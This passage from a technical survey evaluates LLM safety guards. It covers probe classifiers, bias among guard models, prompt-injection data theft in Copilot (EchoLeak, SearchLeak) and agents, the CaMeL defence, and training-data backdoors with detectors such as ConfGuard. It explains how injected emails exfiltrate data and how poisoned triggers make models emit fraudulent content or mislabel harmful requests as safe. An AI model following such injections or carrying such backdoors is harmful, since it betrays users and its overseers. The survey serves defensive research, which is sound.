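They found that M = 16 worked best. Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −2. Averaging the sixteen scores gives −1.375, which lowers the probe's probability of harm from 99.97% to about 20%. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 1 would give 73%, so the probe responds more to sustained evidence than to an isolated spike. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

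Each label covers a whole exchange, which caused another difficulty. Two answers may begin with the same harmless sentence even if only one later turns harmful, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that sentence. The researchers instead weighted the error at each token in proportion to e^(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the token's average score. A token with an average score of 2 then counts about 55 times as much as one with −2. The probe can therefore score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it gets a heavy penalty for a confident false alarm, which would end a good answer.

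On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smallest external classifier and nearly matched the next size up. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to measure its success, which somewhat inflates the result, though equal weights did nearly as well.

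In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% to an external classifier. The decision then uses both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Red teamers made an estimated 198,000 attempts to break this system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but it did not get the system to answer all eight questions.

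The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' figures for all four designs. Cost covers checking only and is relative to the first design.

| Design | Cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
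| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the best supported of these results. The final design uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the first and last designs were equally robust, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the rewards between campaigns.

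Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38-point increase in the small 2025 sample as the baseline. The drop is about a third when measured against its own rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers judged real traffic alongside the live service. That figure counts every flagged query, including any real violations, so precision is unknown without the number of violations.

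Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about cost when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a cascade with two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends only the cases in between to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. They also report a cascade that did better than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

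Those tests covered only prompts, so they are better evidence for the method itself than for using it to check answers. Probes trained on short texts did worse on long ones until the researchers changed how the probe combines its scores. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### How general-purpose guards disagree and whom they block

Anthropic's low refusal rate depends partly on its narrow policy. Most guard models cover many kinds of harm, and even the PGuard variant with the lowest rate flagged an average of 2.32% of real harmless answers, more than 40 times Anthropic's 0.05%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the guard with the best balance on final answers still missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. Google's ShieldGemma models blocked far too much, while several versions of Meta's Llama Guard let too much through.

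Some guards explain their verdicts, which could in principle help an application remove only the offending passage. Wu and colleagues compared the words in these explanations with the passages that justified the correct verdict. On final answers, the best guard's overlap score was only 13.7%. A good explanation in different words would also score poorly, but developers still have little reason, based on this result, to let such a guard choose what to delete.

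Whether a sentence is flagged depends heavily on which guard checks it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard on more than 300,000 sentences from the web. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. The guards flagged different kinds of content. Among sentences that simpler toxicity filters had passed, about two thirds of Llama Guard's alarms concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups.

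Two models can still disagree when given the same written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the rules of the social network Bluesky using Llama 4, a general-purpose model, and a Llama Guard model from the same family. Llama Guard often missed insults and nudity that the policy expressly covered, while Llama 4 followed the policy on insults. A shop that writes its own rules therefore can't assume that a specialised guard model will apply them.

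Stranisci and colleagues also found that all three guards flagged sentences about some groups much more often than sentences about others. The rates below cover only sentences that at least one toxicity filter had already flagged, so they are far higher than they would be for ordinary text.

| Sentences mentioning | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
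| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |

Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, against 26.2% for other regions. The sentences also differed in subject, so this gap does not isolate the effect of the group named. A simple list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, which suggests that many came from sexual material. A cleaner test would change only the group named in each sentence.

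Two annotators judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged, which indicates that these guards often react to a sensitive subject when a human reader sees nothing that needs removing. The figure isn't a false positive rate for chatbot answers, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, asked the annotators whether to remove each from a collection of documents, and gave the guards the sentences as user input.

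### What reviewing answers adds to filtering prompts

Most jailbreak research has tested models without safety filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, added filters to the model's input and output and found that nearly every technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter. Earlier studies therefore probably overstated how often such attacks would succeed in practice. But an application usually runs only one or two filters, not the study's whole set, and the filters varied in how many harmless requests they blocked.

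In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured each stage's contribution separately. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer writes. They placed it around a small language model and tested the system on 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous. Without a filter, the model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. When Jev blocked suspicious prompts, the share of harmful prompts answered fell to 2.4%, but the share of harmless prompts refused rose to 10.8%.

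In a third arrangement, Jev blocked only prompts that scored at least 0.9 and let those below 0.3 through without further review. For prompts that scored in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev judged the answer. The system answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones. Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13, seven of them to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones.

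Most of this arrangement's improvement in refusals came from its more lenient treatment of prompts. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the simple prompt filter's threshold until it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same share as the tiered system, the model answered 4.6% of the harmful ones, fewer than under the original tiered system. Tuning the tiered system as well reduced its figure to 3.9%, but reviewing answers gave no advantage in a separate test on prompts held back from tuning.

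These results are weak evidence about how a well-designed exchange classifier would perform. Jev judged each answer without its prompt, the weakness that Cunningham and colleagues set out to remove. Most of the harmful prompts also stated their purpose openly, so the input filter had already caught nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues sampled attacks in which people had worked to disguise their requests, and the output classifier stopped about three quarters of those that the input classifier had missed. For an application that mainly receives undisguised requests, it makes sense to adjust the prompt filter's threshold first, because that needs no second call to a guard.

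## Model manipulation: outputs that other software displays or executes

An indirect prompt injection, like the instructions in the appliance shop's fraudulent product review, arrives in content the model processes, so the attacker never interacts with the assistant directly. If the model follows the planted instructions, its output may go to a program that displays it, runs it or carries out the action it describes. When the harm happens as that program handles the output, the application can still prevent it after the injection has worked on the model.

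Databases can reliably separate commands from data, but OWASP notes in its 2026 entry on prompt injection that models have no clean equivalent. MITRE compares many of these incidents to second-order SQL injection, an older attack in which text sits harmlessly in a database until another part of the program inserts it into a command. If a model reads outside text, the safest assumption is that an attacker could have written any of its output. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* therefore advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate its responses before passing them to backend functions.

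### One string in four places

Whether an output is dangerous depends on the program that receives it. Suppose the appliance shop's assistant writes this note about an order:

`O'Brien: <b>2-litre</b> kettle`

Nothing in it is malicious. The angle brackets mark HTML tags, which tell a browser how to format a page, and the apostrophe is part of the customer's name.

| Destination | Result if the application pastes the note in unchanged | Matching defence |
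|---|---|---|
| Plain text file | The note appears as written | None needed |
| Web page | The browser prints "2-litre" in bold and hides the tags | Replace `<` with `&lt;` and `>` with `&gt;` |
| Database query with the note between single quotes | The apostrophe ends the quotation early, and the database reports an error | Send the note separately, as a parameter |
| Shell command | The apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes, so the command fails | Pass the note as a separate argument, without a shell |

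Encoding the note for the web page gives `O'Brien: &lt;b&gt;2-litre&lt;/b&gt; kettle`. The browser now displays it correctly, but the apostrophe remains, so the query still fails. An application must therefore apply the defence that fits each destination at the point where the text goes in, rather than clean the output once for all of them.

**In a browser**, markup can run a program as well as make text bold. If injected instructions make the model write a script and the application inserts the answer into a page, the browser runs the script with the customer's login. This long-standing web flaw is called cross-site scripting. Encoding prevents it by making the browser display the script as text. A shop that wants its assistant to use bold type can allow a short list of harmless tags and encode everything else. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, with which the website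 sends the browser a list of the places from which a page may load scripts, images and other material.

**In a database**, the defence is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance with a gap in it, such as `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`, and sends the value for the gap separately. The database has already fixed the structure of the command, so no value can change it. This doesn't help if the model writes the whole query, because its output then determines the structure too. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against executing such queries directly and recommends strict query builders where possible. Using an account that can only read the tables it needs gives further protection, because any command to delete them will fail.

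**In a shell**, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, model output can do whatever the account running it can do. The Isle of Man guidance is never to execute it automatically. But coding assistants have to run code to be useful, and encoding the code would stop it from working. The defence in this case is a sandbox, an isolated environment with few files, no passwords and little or no network access. It limits what the code can reach without checking whether the code is safe.

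Even displaying text in a terminal can be risky, because terminals interpret certain character sequences as formatting commands. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) demonstrated sequences that print white text on a white background, so the user can't see text that the model still receives. An application can avoid this by removing control characters before displaying text.

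### EchoLeak and the chat window

If a chat window displays images, it requests each one from the address given in the model's answer. An address can contain data as well as a location, so the request delivers that data to whoever runs the server. Encoding the output doesn't prevent this if the application is meant to display images and links. As a defence, the application can restrict them to an allow-list of addresses or not display them at all. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon stopped displaying links in its business assistant, Amazon Q, after such a flaw was discovered.

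The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's emails and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how an outsider could send an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, retrieval could bring the email into the same context as the confidential files. Copilot would then write an answer that included an image address containing some of that data, and the chat window would request the image without a click.

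The system failed to separate an outsider's text from the organisation's private data, and both ended up in a single context. Microsoft had three safeguards that should have contained the failure. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it let the email through. An output filter removed external links, but it covered only one of the notations that the chat window could display. The content security policy blocked images from unknown servers but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

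Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the disclosure on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft now strips the overlooked kind of link, along with embedded images, from incoming external content. Its patches also reportedly let organisations keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, though Copilot may then miss a relevant email. A more robust output check would parse the answer with the same software that displays it, then remove every address that isn't on the list, whatever notation the model used.

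EchoLeak was less novel than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an injected email led to a link that sent out private data when the user clicked it. Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, had already seen the same pattern in about a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that it needed no click. Its severity is also disputed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

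Willison attributes such leaks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An assistant that can't read private files or untrusted email is of little use, so the way to send data out is often the easiest of the three to remove.

Two of the EchoLeak weaknesses reappeared in a different form a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search (CVE-2026-42824), which Microsoft has since fixed. The attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address rather than a document, so it wasn't strictly an indirect injection. The link contained text that Copilot treated as the user's instructions, and one click started a search of the victim's mailbox. Microsoft neutralised HTML in Copilot's answers only once they were complete, but the browser displayed each answer as Copilot wrote it and had already requested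 the image. The policy on image addresses also failed, because it allowed Bing, and a Bing service would fetch an outside address.

The streaming guards described earlier may stop an answer only after the user has read something harmful. In SearchLeak, a program acted on the output before it was checked. Varonis recommends sanitizing output as it is displayed and reviewing every allowed domain for services that fetch user-supplied URLs.

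The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it only 6.5, while the US database again gave 7.5. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), describes the attack as directly causing harm. But Varonis reports a demonstration by its own researchers and no victims, so a count of such entries partly measures research activity.

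### Tool calls

An agent's output includes tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as the shop's refunds. Injected text can lead the model to write an unauthorized call that still fits the schema, so the payment software should check the call's arguments against facts it looks up itself. The purchase must belong to the logged-in customer, the refund can't exceed what she paid, and the money may go only to the card she used. The software should also take her identity from the login session, never from the model's output.

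Argument checks work best with least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its job requires. An assistant that summarises email needs a tool for reading a mailbox but not one for sending messages. Isolation by itself achieved little in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which placed an agent based on GPT-4o mini inside a compartment enforced by seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and ran 249 attack cases three times each. When the agent could still call every function, attacks succeeded in 48% of cases, compared with 52% without the compartment. The agent was using functions it was allowed to use, so the kernel had nothing to block.

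For actions that are hard to undo, the application can ask a person to approve the call. It should show the actual recipient, amount or file rather than rely on the model's summary, because an injected instruction could make that summary misleading. OWASP AI Exchange recommends logging each call's arguments and whether a person approved it. It also recommends recording which retrieved passages were in the context, so that an investigator can trace an injection to the document and whoever put it there.

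These controls don't work for actions that take another route. In ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, an email led the agent to send inbox data to an outside address. The request came from the agent's own servers, so a monitor in the user's browser or on the company's network could have missed it. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect. Five of them, including background processes that keep running after the approved call has ended, escape every control placed above the operating-system kernel.

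### Why these checks can be exact

When encoding output, the application replaces every `<`, in attacks and harmless text alike, and a person reading the harmless text sees no difference. Unlike a guard model, encoding doesn't depend on an estimate of whether a text is harmful, so there is no threshold to tune. It also works equally well when attacks are rare, whereas their rarity greatly reduces the precision of a content classifier.

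The checks that do return a verdict enforce rules about form or a recorded fact. Checking "No tags except these four" requires only the text and the published grammar of HTML, and checking "No refund above 100 euros" requires comparing two numbers. These policies are decidable in the terms of Amer and colleagues' theorem, so an exact guard exists, and a programmer can write it in a few lines. A rule such as "No misleading advice about returns" can't be checked this way because no grammar defines which advice is misleading.

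An exact check still has to interpret the text the same way the recipient does, which the link filter in EchoLeak did not. It also has to finish before the recipient acts, and the check in SearchLeak did not. In both incidents, the browser probably enforced its list of allowed addresses perfectly, but the list was wrong for its purpose because it included services that would forward a request elsewhere.

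An exact check also covers only the harm its rule describes. The fraudster's telephone number from the shop's product review contains no tags, queries or links, so it would pass through every encoder unchanged. Only a comparison with the shop's real number would catch it.

### Tracking where a value came from

Arguments are harder to check when the acceptable values depend on the task. The user may have asked to send a document to a new address, or an attacker may have injected that instruction through an email. The address looks the same in both cases, so the application needs to track where it came from.

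CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, records this. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models and on information-flow research from the 1970s onward. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to find the delivery date in a courier's email and send it to her husband.

1. A planning model reads only her request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the email, extract the date, look up her husband's address, send the date there.
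2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the date, the interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which can return a value but can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag recording its origin and who may receive it. Values computed from this one inherit the tag.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, written as a Python function, on the tags of all the arguments. It makes the call only if the policy allows it.

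Instructions hidden in the courier's email can reach only the quarantined model. At worst, that model returns a false date. It can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives its answer as instructions.

Separating the models isn't enough if the plan takes something more sensitive from the document. If the customer had asked the assistant to send her receipt to the address given in the email, an attacker who controlled the email could choose the recipient without changing the plan. The tags let the policy block the sending of private data to an address that came from an outside message, or require her approval first.

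Most of the evidence on how much defenses reduce an agent's usefulness comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks (*PromptArmor*, 2025). The benchmark plants injections in the data the agents read, then compares the final state of each simulated world with the correct one. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system, or about seven fewer tasks out of 97.

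CaMeL takes extra work to set up. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's result before anyone has seen that result, so it needs an exact description of the format. An ordinary agent can look at the result and adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that CaMeL needed such descriptions for every tool to achieve reasonable task completion, but describes providing them as a modest, one-time job. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters. Some requests also fit the design badly, however well the tools are documented. The model can't plan for "Do whatever this email asks" without reading the email, and CaMeL is designed to prevent such content from determining the plan.

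Defences that need fewer resources than CaMeL can reduce task completion by more or less than CaMeL does. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 60.9% of AgentDojo tasks under attack without a defence, 32.0% with a detector for injected text, and 69.9% with a method that repeats the user's request. These scores understate what a good defence could do, because some of the planted attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the bill the agent is supposed to pay. In *CapLite* (2026), which tested small language models, 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) still succeeded against the method that repeats the request.

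Some filters do extremely well on the same benchmark. *PromptArmor* uses another language model to screen outside text before the agent processes it. With GPT-4.1 as the screening model, no attack succeeded, compared with 54.5% without a defence. These scores alone give little reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks, so the case for it rests on attacks outside the benchmark. A screening model has to recognise each new phrasing of an attack, as did the classifier that missed the EchoLeak email. CaMeL's interpreter applies the same policy however persuasive the text is, so its protection depends on people writing the policy correctly and every action going through the interpreter. A filter may be enough for a shop assistant that only answers questions about kettles, but CaMeL's protection seems worth the seven lost tasks for an agent that can move money or forward confidential files.

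### Why OWASP moved output handling down and agency up

Improper output handling fell to last place in OWASP's 2026 ranking as all five entries that had been below it overtook it. One of them, excessive agency, rose from sixth to third. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry's scope grew even as it fell, and now includes terminals that act on formatting sequences and chat windows that automatically fetch outside material, the route used in EchoLeak. Invicti, which sells security-testing software, attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent.

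The drop in rank doesn't prove that these flaws have become rarer, because the practitioners' vote carries three quarters of the weight and the incident record only one quarter. OWASP warns against the same inference for prompt injection, which would fall out of the top ten if ranked by incident counts alone. It argues that teams' efforts to fight injection keep many successful attacks out of public databases. The same could be true of output handling, since web developers have had decades to make encoding and parameterised queries routine, but this is a guess.

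The case for moving excessive agency up the list is stronger, because both the vote and the incidents supported it. OWASP traces the risk to tools with unnecessary functions, permissions broader than the task requires, and actions that nobody has to confirm. As companies give models more tools, these faults mean that a manipulated answer can trigger a payment or delete a file. In OWASP's announcement of the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity concludes that the work is "to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

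The two entries also overlap. If an injected email makes an agent forward a confidential file, an investigator could blame the unchecked tool call or the permission to send files at all. Removing the permission is often the better first fix, because it also prevents the same harm when the model makes a mistake without being attacked. OWASP's general advice to developers, according to Infosecurity Magazine, is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit both what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

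## Data poisoning: hidden triggers and the traces they leave in outputs

A prompt injection has to reach the model's context while the application is running. An attacker who poisons the training data acts much earlier, planting a backdoor that a single word in the context may be enough to trigger. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoors that the attacker triggers with a rare string from those that ordinary users trigger by accident, for example by typing a politician's name. In the second case, the attacker can spread propaganda through the model without ever using it.

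### How a model learns a backdoor

During training, a model learns to use any clue that helps it predict the next token. Suppose an attacker slips several hundred invented conversations into the appliance shop's fine-tuning data. In each one, the customer's message contains the word "velmora" and the reply gives a fraudulent phone number for refunds. The word is the only thing that reliably separates these conversations from the genuine ones, so the model learns to link it with the fraudulent number. Training on the genuine conversations still reinforces normal replies, so customers who don't use the word don't get that number.

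A trigger can work through components the model already uses for normal behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, in models of up to 24 billion parameters. These models had triggers planted during pretraining (the first, general stage of training) that switch the output to another language. Between three and six of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for the normal choice of language.

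Ordinary testing misses backdoors because the test questions don't contain the trigger. Trying triggers at random is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences. Benchmark scores also help little. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models and found that their average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of cleanly trained versions.

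### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model regardless of its size. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an unrealistic amount of text, so bigger models seemed safer.

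They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

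Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the m tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_m, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m))^(1/m)

For four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If every token in a text had a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity would be 1,000.

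The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was visibly degraded by that point. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase then exceeded 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens for the largest. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack.

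Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the trigger worked, and the model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly different. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The appliance shop therefore can't count on a large number of good conversations to offset a few hundred bad ones.

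Further training on clean text sometimes weakens a backdoor. In another experiment, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger slowly became less reliable, and the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule.

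The study does not show that 250 web pages could compromise a finished commercial chatbot. Developers train a model further after pretraining to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive this further training. Gibberish and language switching are also simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more poisoned examples.

### Gibberish, fixed strings and ConfGuard

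Gibberish is easy for an output check to detect, and customers would also notice it. The application can compute the perplexity of each answer with a second, trusted model and block anything above a threshold. Tracking codes and rare languages will cause some false alarms, but perplexity rose by more than 200 in the experiment, so the threshold can be lenient. The main damage is that the service stops working for anyone whose message contains the trigger.

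A fluent malicious sentence is harder to detect. Its perplexity is ordinary when another model measures it, and the shop can't search for the false telephone number without knowing it. ConfGuard, which Wang and colleagues propose, instead looks for the unusually high probabilities that a poisoned model assigns to the words it generates.

The certainty comes from repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, always with the same target sentence, and training makes three passes over the data, the model sees the target

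10,000 × 0.10 × 3 = 3,000 times

but each genuine answer only three times. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a text that occurred 359 times in training was extremely likely to come out word for word. Normal writing has branch points, where several continuations are plausible and the probability of the likeliest token drops. A heavily repeated target has almost none.

ConfGuard checks the probability of the most likely token at each step. If the probability is above 0.99, it adds one to a counter; otherwise it resets the counter to zero. When the counter passes 10, ConfGuard stops the answer and reports a backdoor. The table shows how this works on an invented reply from the shop's assistant, treating each word or group of digits as one token.

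| Tokens | Highest probability at each step | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| We, stock, three | 0.71, 0.48, 0.83 | 0, 0, 0 |
| kettles, full stop | 0.993, 0.995 | 1, 2 |
| For | 0.62 | 0 |
| refunds, call, 0800, 555, 0199 | 0.994, 0.998, 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| and, quote, your, card, number | 0.997, 0.999, 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| today | 0.999 | 11: stop |

The counter resets at "For" because the second sentence could have begun in many ways, but each later token in that sentence has only one likely option. A customer watching the text appear would read the telephone number before ConfGuard stopped the answer, unless the shop held back the latest eleven tokens.

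Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models they had fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned. The five attacks used rare words, a particular sentence structure, or the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry as the trigger. The target output was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The table gives the average detection rate, then the average false positive rate.

| Model | SIQA (social questions) | UltraChat (conversation) | CommonsenseQA (general questions) |
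|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

ConfGuard's check adds very little time, raising the average per answer from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds in a test with Llama. The problem is that it flags too many harmless answers. It flagged 60.1% of Qwen's harmless answers to CommonsenseQA when the target was a web address and the trigger was rare words. Even at the 5.3% false positive rate measured for Llama on UltraChat, there would be about 530 false alarms for every real one if one answer in 10,000 contained the target.

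The 10% poisoning rate also makes detection easier, because each extra repetition raises the probability the model assigns to the target. When Wang and colleagues varied the rate, detection stayed near 100% on two datasets, but on CommonsenseQA it rose gradually and came close to 100% only at a poisoning rate of around 15%. An attacker who succeeds with fewer examples may leave a fainter trace. The gibberish from the 250-document experiment would probably leave no such trace, since the model can't assign a high probability to any particular random token.

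### When certainty is a poor guide

A clean model can be very certain too. In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) retested ConfGuard on four models, using general instructions and a summarisation dataset. Its average false positive rate for long target strings ranged from 16.4% to 32.9%, well above most of the original figures. They attribute this to simple factual questions, which a good model answers predictably. A shop's own training data would add more false positives. If thousands of its training conversations end with "Is there anything else I can help you with today?", the model will write that sentence with near-total certainty, for the same reason that it would write a poisoned one. The shop could exempt such phrases once somebody has checked them.

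ConfGuard also can't detect a string of fewer than eleven tokens. When the target was a phrase of about three words, its average detection rate in the retest was 0.05%.

Pang and colleagues' alternative reads the 20 highest token probabilities at each step instead of one. It rescales them to add up to 1 and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

e = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q₂₀ ln q₂₀)

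DualSentinel flags an answer when the average entropy over the latest five tokens stays below 0.01, without much fluctuation, for six steps in a row, or for fewer steps if the answer then ends. For comparison, entropy is 0.69 when two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and about 0.008 when one has 0.999 and the other 0.001. DualSentinel then reruns the request with an added instruction to rephrase the task creatively. A harmless answer should change, but a backdoor should produce the same string because the trigger is still in the request. DualSentinel confirms an attack only if the low entropy returns.

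The second run reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. For long target strings, the false alarm rate still averages between 4.0% and 13.2%, although Pang and colleagues describe it as near zero, and detection ranges from 96.5% to 99.5%. For short strings, detection averaged 92.3%, but each string was the entire answer, which makes it easier to catch than a short phrase inside an otherwise normal reply. Half of the models in these tests faced prompt injections rather than backdoors, since an injected order to print an exact text produces the same kind of certainty.

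*BackFlush* (2026) argues that ConfGuard becomes impractical when one trigger has several possible targets. This seems only partly right. Several next tokens are plausible where the targets diverge, which resets the counter, but the rest of a long target could still be certain enough to flag.

The objection is stronger if there is no fixed target. An attacker can use examples that share a behaviour but not their wording, so no sentence repeats thousands of times. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that a trigger for insecure code lowered the entropy of a model's output less than a trigger for one fixed sentence did.

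Other checks can still catch some of these backdoors. If the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, a guard model can flag the forbidden content in the answer as it would after a jailbreak, even if the trigger is unknown. A backdoor that makes the model disparage one person is harder to detect, because each answer may comply with the policy. Hughes and colleagues built such models to target a well-known businessman. Any question about him acted as the trigger, so no special word was needed. Answers containing false facts or unsafe code can look just as normal.

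A guard model, which checks for harmful content, can itself contain a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned models to label requests "safe" or "unsafe", with a trigger that changes "unsafe" to "safe". For five of the six models, the trigger worked on at least 70% of harmful requests in the strongest version. ConfGuard needs a sequence to measure, so it can't be applied to a one-word label. An organisation that downloads a guard model from an unknown publisher therefore takes the same risk as with any other model.

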